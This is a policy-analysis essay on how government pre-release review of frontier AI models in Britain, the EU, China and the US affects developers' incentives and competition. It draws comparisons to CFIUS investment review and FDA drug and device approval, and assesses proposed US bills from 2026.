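Baidu's Ernie Bot was the first prominent case. Baidu presented it on March 16, 2023, to invited users and to businesses that applied for access, and opened it to the public 168 days later, on August 31. The Measures had been in force for only the last 16 of those days, but a draft the regulator published in April already called for a security assessment.

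Baidu was also still improving the model, so the regulator may not have caused the whole delay. But the regulator very probably set the final date. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai) opened chatbots to the public on the same day as Baidu, and four competitors are unlikely to have all finished their products on the same day.

Developers have since learned to work around the wait. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A company can therefore test a model internally, sell it to businesses for internal use or launch it abroad while its filing is pending.

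A Chinese developer can also publish the weights on a foreign website for developers without first getting a filing number, because that isn't the same as running a chatbot for the Chinese public. It's less clear how the exemption applies to a download site inside China. Anyone who uses the weights to build a public chatbot in China still has to deal with the regulator, so the filing system controls what ordinary Chinese users see but has much less effect on when the rest of the world gets the model.

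Foreign governments then test these models after release, because they have no earlier opportunity. The British and American institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The British institute also estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

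### Force, delay and avoidance

| | Britain | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do before launch | Nothing | Prepare documents and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce risks | Pass a security assessment and get a filing accepted |
| Can officials stop a launch? | No | Not by withholding approval, but they can restrict a model or order it off the market | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
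| Documented delay | None | None clearly due to the AI Act; months due to privacy and competition law | Months in some cases |
| Easiest way to avoid it | Decline the test | Keep the product out of Europe | Sell to businesses, launch abroad or publish the weights |

The EU's power to order a model off the market resembles what the US government did to Fable 5, but a developer can prepare for it more easily. The duties are public, the Commission has to follow a written procedure, and the company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic got less than a day's warning and a letter with no details. The Commission's power is new, so nobody yet knows how quickly it would act if a model turned out to be dangerous soon after release.

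Britain's system is the easiest for developers to leave and probably delays them least. Yet the leading American companies have mostly kept submitting models, because the testers are good at finding problems and don't hold up launches. When Anthropic did leave the British institute out, it was limiting the model to American organisations and coordinating wider access with the US government, so the length of British tests doesn't seem to have been the reason.

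Avoiding the European or Chinese rules costs more, because the developer gives up customers. Meta could afford to keep a free model out of the EU, but a company that sells subscriptions would lose income every day it stayed out. A Chinese developer that wants foreign users loses little by publishing weights before the filing is complete, and doing so can promote the chatbot it releases later.

The EU's AI Act excuses free, open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw such a model from the European market, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

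## Who gains when only some developers are reviewed?

When officials delay one company's model, customers can buy from a competitor that isn't waiting. The competitor's model may fall below the government's threshold for hacking ability. The competitor may also be based abroad, or it may publish open weights, which nobody can withdraw. How much the delayed company loses depends on how many customers come back.

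Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 businesses a day choose an AI supplier. A lab would win 300 of them with its new model but only 100 with its old one, so it misses out on 2,800 customers during a 14-day review. If they can switch by changing a setting, most may do so on launch day. But if a quarter of them sign long contracts or rebuild their software around the rival's model, the lab loses 700 for good. A lasting loss like this makes releasing alone more tempting in the two-lab game.

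### What customers did without Fable 5

Some of the most detailed public data on June 2026 comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used this data to calculate weekly changes in the shares of eight AI developers, six of which are shown below. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and went offline on June 12.

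| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

According to the post, Z.ai's GLM models took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after launch week. The figures only weakly support this. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, and no government had banned its models. Launch week was also unusually good for Anthropic. Measured from the week before launch, its share fell by only 1.5 points. Because total traffic was growing, the number of tokens Anthropic handled rose from about 4.6 trillion in the first week of June to about 5.6 trillion in the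 last.

*Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and published the weights a few days later. Z.ai must have been developing the model before the ban, and it would probably have won users without it, since its price per token was a tenth of Fable 5's. But the ban gave Z.ai a sales pitch. The company's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that GLM-5.2 was fully open.

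American businesses mostly stayed with Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses data from Ramp's corporate spending platform, reports that 43.5% of them paid for Anthropic's products in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a further rise to 43.8% in August. These figures would not show if a company kept its subscription but moved half its work elsewhere.

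Anthropic's revenue also recovered. The ban was the main reason its growth suffered in June, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, *Financial Times*, 2026). By July its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter as a whole, but by then customers also had GPT-5.6 and a wider choice of cheap models.

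The ban's timing probably limited the damage. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's judgment that businesses had built little around Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only about 72 hours. Businesses could also go back to Anthropic's older models. A ban on a model that companies had relied on for six months would do more harm.

Subscribers returned quickly when Fable 5 became available again. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended free access several times and blamed the uneven rollout on unexpectedly high demand. Businesses that paid by the token were less keen. In its first month back, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. In July, they spent three and a half times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to Ramp figures reproduced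 in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026).

Analysts and investors told Hammond that the main reason was price. But Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data retention rules that the Trump administration had imposed on Fable 5. A lab can keep losing customers to competitors over a rule like that long after a ban ends, so the conditions imposed in a review may hurt it more than the delay.

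### What customers did while GPT-5.6 was limited

Anthropic seems to have gained little from its head start in early July, when Fable 5 was available again and access to GPT-5.6 was still limited. Over all of July, Ramp's customers spent about a third more on GPT-5.6 Sol than on Fable 5, even though Sol was on general sale for eight fewer days. Sol cost half as much per token.

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion. Hammond's sources credited the launch of GPT-5.6. A 13-day wait evidently didn't spoil the launch of a good, fairly cheap model. The effect of a 60-day wait is harder to know, because many more customers would have had to choose a supplier in that time.

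A competitor can take sales from a lab in review without having the best model. In late July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which is smaller and cheaper than Fable 5, and within a month businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Anthropic makes both models, so it kept the revenue, but a rival with a model just below the government's threshold could take sales from a lab whose flagship was stuck in review.

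### The argument that review helps China

Critics of review argue that Chinese developers gain whenever review delays American models. No American official can delay a Chinese launch, and China's filing rules let developers publish weights abroad before regulators approve a chatbot at home. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) writes that the White House's August framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the ones Washington worries about most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

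The Fable 5 ban made this argument more persuasive. Z.ai's shares rose, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Shen that "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created". 赵 reports in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大* that analysts at the Chinese broker Orient Securities predicted businesses would start to prefer a model they could run themselves over the most capable one. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them regardless of what the US or Chinese government decides.

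The usual reply is that a delay of weeks matters little when Chinese models are months behind. Britain's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. Coding tests comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8, which was already weaker than Fable 5, gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, which sets long programming tasks (74.4 against 75.1), but scored half as much on the harder SWE-Marathon (13 against 26).

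Taking the British estimate, the table shows how much of the American lead a delay would use up.

| Delay to American models | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 11% | 6% |
| 30 days, the June order's limit for government access | 25% | 14% |
| 60 days, if trusted partners then get another 30 | 49% | 28% |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 74% | 42% |

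The reply works well for a delay like GPT-5.6's. It is much weaker for the 60-day delay that the order allows, and it fails for a 90-day delay if the lead is only four months. David Sacks therefore had a better case against the May draft than critics have against a 30-day review.

These losses don't add up from one launch to the next, provided that developers keep working at the same speed. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the lead shrinks by 30 days only once. But the reviews could slow developers down. The June order doesn't stop a company from using its own model during the review, but Nolan, citing Axios, reports that the framework would keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit employees' access. If researchers lose their best tool for a month during every review, each review could also delay the next model.

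The reply also assumes that customers buy whichever model is best, and many don't. 宋 (2026) reported in China's *National Business Daily* (*中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑*) that by June 28 Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter for nine weeks in a row, starting in late April, about six weeks before the ban. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 33% of the site's traffic in June, down from 72% a year earlier.

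The trend continued after both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that their tokens cost roughly ten times as much as those from open models. At that price difference, many customers would have switched even without reviews or bans.

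OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers who compare prices, so they switch faster than ordinary companies. According to Ramp, only 6.1% of American businesses that used AI in July paid for platforms that serve open models, and some of those models aren't Chinese. The share had grown by 0.2 points in a month, and at that pace it would take more than a year and a half to reach 10%. Businesses buying AI for the first time still chose American companies.

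The heaviest spenders, who matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, are switching to open models sooner. Ramp says they increasingly pay for them, and Fortune (2026) reports from Ramp's data that frontier models' share of business usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. But the savings can be smaller than list prices suggest. *Quantitative Analysis* says that GLM-5.2 needed about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. It also quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning companies would send some jobs to the Chinese model and keep the rest where they were.

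Ramp's data covers only American businesses. Foreign businesses have more reason to worry because the June order was aimed at them. Shen describes developers and businesses around the world reconsidering their dependence on American technology, and Fortune suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to home-grown models, although "Europe has no real answer". By August, analysts and investors told Hammond that politics mattered less to customers than price and performance.

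The China argument is stronger against sudden bans than against reviews with a fixed length, because a German manufacturer can plan for a new model to arrive 30 days late but not for losing a model overnight. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about a ban.

### Large developers and their smaller competitors

Large developers have lobbied hard to shorten reviews, but reviews may also protect them from smaller competitors. Some of the costs, such as lawyers, secure computers and staff to answer officials' questions, are similar for a company of any size. A hypothetical cost of $20 million per model would be 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the July rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz, so it could easily survive a month's delay that might ruin a company with one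 product and little cash.

The White House added to the suspicion by writing its framework with comments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials share the classified threshold with developers only "as appropriate", The Next Web reports. A person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room, though Forlini reports that several smaller companies attended. A start-up that wasn't invited cannot read the rules it may one day have to follow.

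Even the companies involved may not know exactly which models the rules cover. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks, but Nolan's source said that officials hadn't clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A large company can call someone at the White House for clarification.

Open-source developers don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Officials don't certify that a model is safe, but a hospital choosing between two products might reasonably trust the one that government experts had examined. Open-source companies could therefore lose sales because of an exemption that saves them time.

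Defenders of review reply that a high threshold spares small firms, such as a start-up that makes a customer-service chatbot. If the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, the threshold also rises as the technology improves, and the burden stays on the few leading companies. Review would then handicap those companies rather than protect them, because, as Nolan notes, companies trying to catch up would face fewer obligations.

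That reply depends on the words "state-of-the-art". Without them, a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year as strong hacking abilities became cheaper to build. If developers outside the leading group are four to seven months behind, some of them could match the best models of June 2026 by early 2027. Those words would keep them exempt, because the leaders would have better models by then. Only companies that have seen the framework can check whether it includes the words.

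A high threshold also does not help the many start-ups that build their products on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, a start-up outside that group had to wait while any competitor in the group could use the model.

### Who gets to be a trusted partner?

Early access is meant to help trusted partners repair their systems, but it also gives them a commercial advantage. OpenAI's partners could use GPT-5.6 in the company's coding tool, which is as useful for building ordinary products as for fixing security holes.

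Most businesses would gain only a little from getting a model 13 days early. Cybersecurity companies would gain more, because safeguards on the public versions of these models block much of the work they do. A security firm with access to Mythos can look for flaws that a competitor using Fable 5 can't investigate in the same way. That advantage continues after general release, because the public version has the stricter safeguards.

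The government's list of trusted partners is secret, according to Nolan. Most of the known names, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, come from Project Glasswing, which began before the order.

It makes sense to start with companies like these because a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software can expose hundreds of millions of people, who benefit when it is fixed early. But this also gives the newest tools to companies that already dominate their markets. A small bank may run the same vulnerable software as JPMorganChase and have fewer engineers to repair it.

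Developers have always picked their own early testers, often for commercial reasons. Government approval adds the risk that a company will get early access because its chief executive is friendly with officials, or lose it after criticising the president. Altman complained about this when OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6: "I don't like the government picking winners and losers for access to AI." OpenAI also had a commercial interest in objecting, because it lost a sale every time officials turned away a customer.

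So far there is little evidence of favouritism. In the best-documented dispute over a partner, which was about the South Korean telecommunications company, officials were worried about security, even if they were mistaken. However, outsiders can't see the list, so they would struggle to spot a political choice.

Companies might also use the system against rivals by reporting flaws in their models to officials. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 is a poor example of this, because Amazon stood to lose from the ban. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and its stake had produced more than half of its record profit the previous quarter, according to Fortune. A competitor without such a stake would have a stronger motive to exaggerate.

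Officials could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing each list of partners, and the criteria for choosing them, once the model is on general sale. They might still need to leave out companies that hold a version with its hacking safeguards removed, since thieves would then know where to look for it.

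## What do drug, device and investment reviews show?

Government review of frontier models is too new to have produced much data. But the United States has reviewed foreign investments, new drugs and medical devices for decades, and there are figures on how companies and officials behave under each system.

### Foreign investment: voluntary filing under threat

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether a foreign investor's stake in an American business threatens national security. Nine government bodies sit on the committee, and the Treasury chairs it. For most deals, the buyer and seller can choose whether to notify the committee.

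If they do, they can send either a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. The committee can add an investigation of up to 45 days, and another 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If it still has concerns that no conditions would resolve, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

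Companies file because clearance comes with a "safe harbor". Once the committee clears a deal, neither it nor the president will reopen the case unless, for example, the parties gave false information or seriously broke an agreement with the government. Unfiled deals have no such protection. Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) warns that the committee has reviewed deals years after they closed and can impose restrictions or recommend that the president order the buyer to sell. By then the buyer may have merged the two companies' staff and products, so a forced sale would hurt it far more than waiting a few weeks for clearance.

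In 2025 the committee assessed 140 declarations and 207 notices. According to the parties, the law required 51 of the declarations, and they submitted the other 89 voluntarily. The committee doesn't give the same breakdown for notices.

The committee also looks for deals that nobody filed. According to Steptoe, in 2025 the committee started with thousands of possibly relevant transactions, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. Most unfiled deals therefore cause their owners no trouble, though a sensitive deal is much riskier than average. The threat of being caught persuades companies to file largely because a forced sale is so expensive.

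Filing rarely leads to a presidential ban. Companies filed 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025, and presidents issued decisions on only nine of the deals. The committee stops deals more often than this suggests, because companies tend to give up before the president gets involved. In 2025, they abandoned seven deals after the committee either found no adequate fix or proposed conditions they wouldn't accept.

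This is the closest match to the position of an AI developer after June 2026, when the government showed that it could take a model off the market. But an AI developer gets less protection and less certainty by submitting. A safe harbor brings the chance of a shutdown after submission (*p₁* in the decision rule set out earlier) close to zero, and the June order offers nothing similar. An investor also knows the committee's deadlines and has a legal right to confidentiality, whereas much of what an AI developer can expect is in an unpublished framework.

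The government couldn't simply copy the investment safe harbor for AI. A cleared investment stays cleared even if the committee overlooked something. Under the same rule, a model would stay on sale even after someone discovered an easy way to make it attack banks. Officials could make a narrower promise, for example not to ban a model over a weakness they had already seen and accepted. This would give developers a reason to disclose weaknesses, but it would not have protected Anthropic from a complaint about a technique that Amazon discovered after launch.

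Until 2018, filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was voluntary. Congress was worried mainly about Chinese investors, some with state backing, who were buying small stakes in American technology companies. Many of these deals were outside the committee's powers, and the parties had little reason to volunteer the others. That year, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended the committee's powers to some minority stakes. It also led to compulsory filing for certain deals involving critical technologies or buyers in which a foreign government has a substantial interest.

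The threat of a forced sale is also weak when an investor wants knowledge, because the investor will still know how the technology works after selling the shares. A ban after release is just as weak against open-weight AI models. The 2018 argument for compulsory filing is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly leaves out.

Compulsory filing doesn't guarantee that everyone files. According to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the committee formally found two failures to make a required filing in 2025 but disclosed no penalties that year.

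AI testers could borrow one of the committee's newer ideas more easily. In 2025 the US Treasury launched a pilot programme that collects detailed information from foreign investors before they have a deal to file. An AI developer could explain its security arrangements and monitoring months before a launch, so that testers could spend the whole review window on the model.

### Drug approval: the effect of deadlines on reviewers

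A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the early 1990s, companies were complaining about the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency committed to deadlines in return.

By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law requires the FDA to meet a deadline, and a drug isn't automatically approved if the agency misses one.

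Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether review deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs hastily. They compared how often safety problems later emerged in drugs approved in the two months before a deadline and in drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
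|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such problems. If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, the study's main estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline, with an interval from under 3% to about 36%.

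The FDA disputed the findings. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers and was sending the journal a detailed letter. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the differences between the two data sets weren't small. He also said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

The study compared the odds of trouble in each group, not just the number of problems, so Throckmorton's last point doesn't refute it. But the point does mean that the comparison group was small and perhaps unusual. A drug approved well before its deadline may have been an easy case, with a clear benefit and few side effects. Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had often taken even longer.

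*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The evidence for a link is therefore reasonable, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the effect. It is much clearer that deadlines cause decisions to bunch up, since the researchers and the FDA agree on that.

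Investment reviewers use all their time too, as CFIUS figures for 2025 show:

| Type of case | Time limit | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 30 days |
| Notice closed in the first review | 45 days | 45 days |
| Notice closed after an investigation | Normally 90 days | 91 days |

The last figure exceeds the limit because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next working day. The figures leave out days when government shutdowns paused the time limit.

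An AI developer should therefore expect a review of "up to 30 days" to take about 30 days, even if reviewers have no concerns about the model. A developer that would accept a 14-day review but not a 30-day one, as in the earlier example, would be unwise to submit in the hope of a quick answer.

A fixed window could also affect which tests officials run. A tester with 30 days will start with tests that reliably produce a result in that time, and may put off a long simulated attack or a slow search for jailbreaks. Britain's AISI ran short of time in this way when testing Fable 5. Deadlines can also coincide. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, so full reviews of both would have ended in the same week.

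But the FDA evidence may not predict which mistake a hurried AI tester would make. If an FDA reviewer does nothing, the drug stays off the market and the company complains, whereas the June order lets an AI developer go ahead if the tester does nothing. A tester who finds something odd on day 28 and can't yet explain it might stay silent, as a hurried drug reviewer might. Or the tester's superiors might ask the developer for more time, which is easy because they don't have to meet any published standard to do so. Asking for more time seems more likely after the embarrassment over Fable 5.

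CFIUS has formal ways to get more time. It answered 36 of the 140 declarations in 2025 by asking for a full notice, which starts a longer review. Companies also withdrew 61 notices and filed 51 of them again, which restarts the review period. Steptoe attributes this to complex deals that needed more time, partly to negotiate conditions. An AI company might likewise agree to a "voluntary" extension if it thought the alternative was an export control order, so a 30-day limit protects a developer only if it can safely refuse an extension.

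### Medical devices: the cost of going first

The FDA must also approve high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, before companies can sell them. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared approval times for the first device of each kind with those for later ones. An earlier version of the paper covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

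The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one, which implies waits of roughly 28 and 21 months. Going first brings no such delay in drug approval, where the second drug in a market waited about a week longer than the first, according to research cited in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014).

Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news story about the research, puts the cost of the extra wait for the company that goes first at $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Stern estimated that the delay uses up 16% to 21% of the time the company could expect to have the market to itself and costs it about 8% of the device's lifetime revenue.

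Stern found little support for the idea that the wait is longer because regulators need time to understand a new technology. One test used implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first one in the 1980s, and from 1997 it put some newer designs, such as those with two electrodes in the heart, in separate categories. The first device in each new category still had a longer wait, even though the FDA already knew how defibrillators worked.

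Uncertainty about the application seems to have mattered more. The first company in a category had to work out with the FDA what evidence to submit and in what form, and later companies could follow its example. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business. Nine is a small sample, and the FDA may have written guidance mainly for devices it had already learned to review quickly. Even so, the finding fits the defibrillator evidence well.

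If AI review works the same way, the first lab whose model reaches a new level of hacking ability will wait while officials decide what to test, and its rivals will benefit from those decisions. The first lab's lead shrinks by however much longer it waits than the next lab. Suppose the second lab waits 20 days and the first waits 34% longer, or about 27 days. The first lab loses seven days, which is a small part of a four-month lead but half of a two-week one.

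The events of 2026 fit this pattern loosely. Anthropic was the first to put a model of Mythos's class on general sale, and officials treated it more harshly than they later treated OpenAI. But Anthropic was also on bad terms with the administration, so officials might have treated it more harshly even if it hadn't been first.

A longer review for the first lab to submit a new kind of model could reduce risk-taking. It would make winning slightly less valuable, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when winning matters less to them. But in a voluntary system, only labs that submit their models would face the longer review. A lab whose model had a new and alarming ability would therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it until a competitor had been through the first review.

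Smaller companies may be more reluctant to make the first device in a category. Fierce Biotech reports that private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of first devices. Stern argues that a long wait hurts companies with little money more, though small companies might also find pioneering research harder to pay for. A penalty for going first would hurt an AI start-up more than a leading lab, as would the other burdens of review.

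Other research on devices disagrees about whether the United States reviews them too strictly. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European rules and concluded that the stricter American tests gave buyers valuable information. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, and Europe would have gained from more testing. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others. Companies developed more and better new technologies in the types with relaxed rules, and the gains were largest among small and inexperienced firms.

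These findings are compatible if the tests are useful and most of the uncertainty about how to apply serves no purpose. Officials could reduce that uncertainty for AI developers by publishing what a submission should contain and how they will handle disagreements, without revealing the classified hacking tests.

### Limits of the comparison

An approved drug remains the same molecule, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a high-risk device usually needs another FDA review. AI developers constantly change their products by updating a model or building something new on it, as OpenAI did with its always-on agents. A government that approved a model would have to decide which changes needed a new review. Officials who reviewed every change would never finish, but they could miss launches like OpenAI's agents if they reviewed only new models.

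AI models are also replaced too quickly for FDA timetables to work. Fable 5.2 came out five months after Fable 5, whereas the first device in a category waits an extra 7.2 months and a standard drug review takes ten months. The percentages in these studies are therefore a better guide to AI than the number of months.

The hardest difference to overcome is that there is no agreed test of whether an AI model is safe. Anthropic and the administration, for example, disagreed about whether the Fable 5 bypass mattered. A drug company, by contrast, can give one group of patients a drug and another a placebo, then count how many in each group recover or die. Reviewers may argue about whether the benefits justify the side effects, but they can usually agree on what the trial measured.

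Attackers make such a test harder to design for AI models, because they can study the results and look for ways around a model's safeguards. A trial of several thousand patients gives a fair idea of how a drug will affect the next million, because nobody is trying to defeat the treatment. A model could pass every test and become much more dangerous the next day if someone posts a new jailbreak online.

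This also limits what published guidance could achieve. The FDA could tell device makers what evidence to provide because it had a fairly good idea of what a safe device looked like. A clear checklist from AI officials could speed up every review, but a model that met all the requirements might still be unsafe.

It will be a long time before anyone can measure the effects of AI review as well as Stern measured those of device approval. Stern had 847 approvals to compare. At the recent pace of about six frontier launches every three months, AI developers would need 35 years to launch that many models.

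## How would proposed laws change developers' incentives?

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier models, and Anthropic had been circulating its own draft. Of the four, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other three would allow release unless someone intervened, though the SAFE AI Act would first place government testers inside the company.

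### Three bills and a draft

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced his bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

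Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. In the table, a dash means the point is unclear, and the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and penalties come from earlier versions of the bill.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
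|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the company | Independent verifiers with a federal licence | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Approval before release? | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards | No | No |
| Who can block a model, and on what proof | The government, by withholding approval | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | The government; in an earlier version, a court at an attorney general's request | A federal court, if Commerce shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
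| Time limits | — | Emergency powers almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | Safety report due by launch, verifiers' reports at least twice a year | Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Penalties | — | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm to third parties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | — |

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That description fits Fable 5 better than GPT-6 Astra. Commerce had to "approve" Fable 5 before it came back, whereas Sam Altman called GPT-6 Astra's review voluntary.

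None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican.

Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, judged in October that a deal was a long way off on a reported bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which is probably the same bill.

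### What each bill does to the decision rule

The MONITOR Act's licence requirement would make unapproved releases illegal. If that raised the chance that a model released without review is shut down from 40% to 100%, the benefits of submitting in the decision rule's 14-day example would rise from $198 million to $486 million. The developer would then accept a review of up to 44 days, instead of just under 16.

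A licence therefore gives developers a much stronger reason not to skip review, but it doesn't shorten the review and may lengthen it. Officials who run a voluntary system have to keep the wait tolerable or companies will stop submitting models, whereas a licensing office doesn't face that risk. Developers would have good reason to fight for a deadline in the bill.

Licensing is most effective at making rivals wait too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that a law was needed to require them at every company. In the two-lab game, a rule that binds both labs gets them to submit their models when neither would do so alone. Such a rule would do little to constrain a Chinese developer that publishes its weights on a foreign website.

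The SAFE AI Act could delay a launch by fewer days than the June executive order, because government staff already working inside a company can test a model while its engineers are still building the safeguards. But those staff would test models before public release and also before internal use, and the order doesn't ask for tests before internal use. A slow test could therefore delay the next model as well as the current one, which would affect developers even when they weren't ready to launch.

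The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In the earlier example, the developer with moderate doubts about its model skipped a voluntary review because submitting would have cost it $26 million more than it gained. With liability, it would want an outside check if it expected the check to save it more than that in damages. Liability creates this incentive only if courts can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay for it.

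A third part of the bill deals with the race. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them, and could enforce those limits. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This bill comes closer than any other to the common speed limit in Gan's model.

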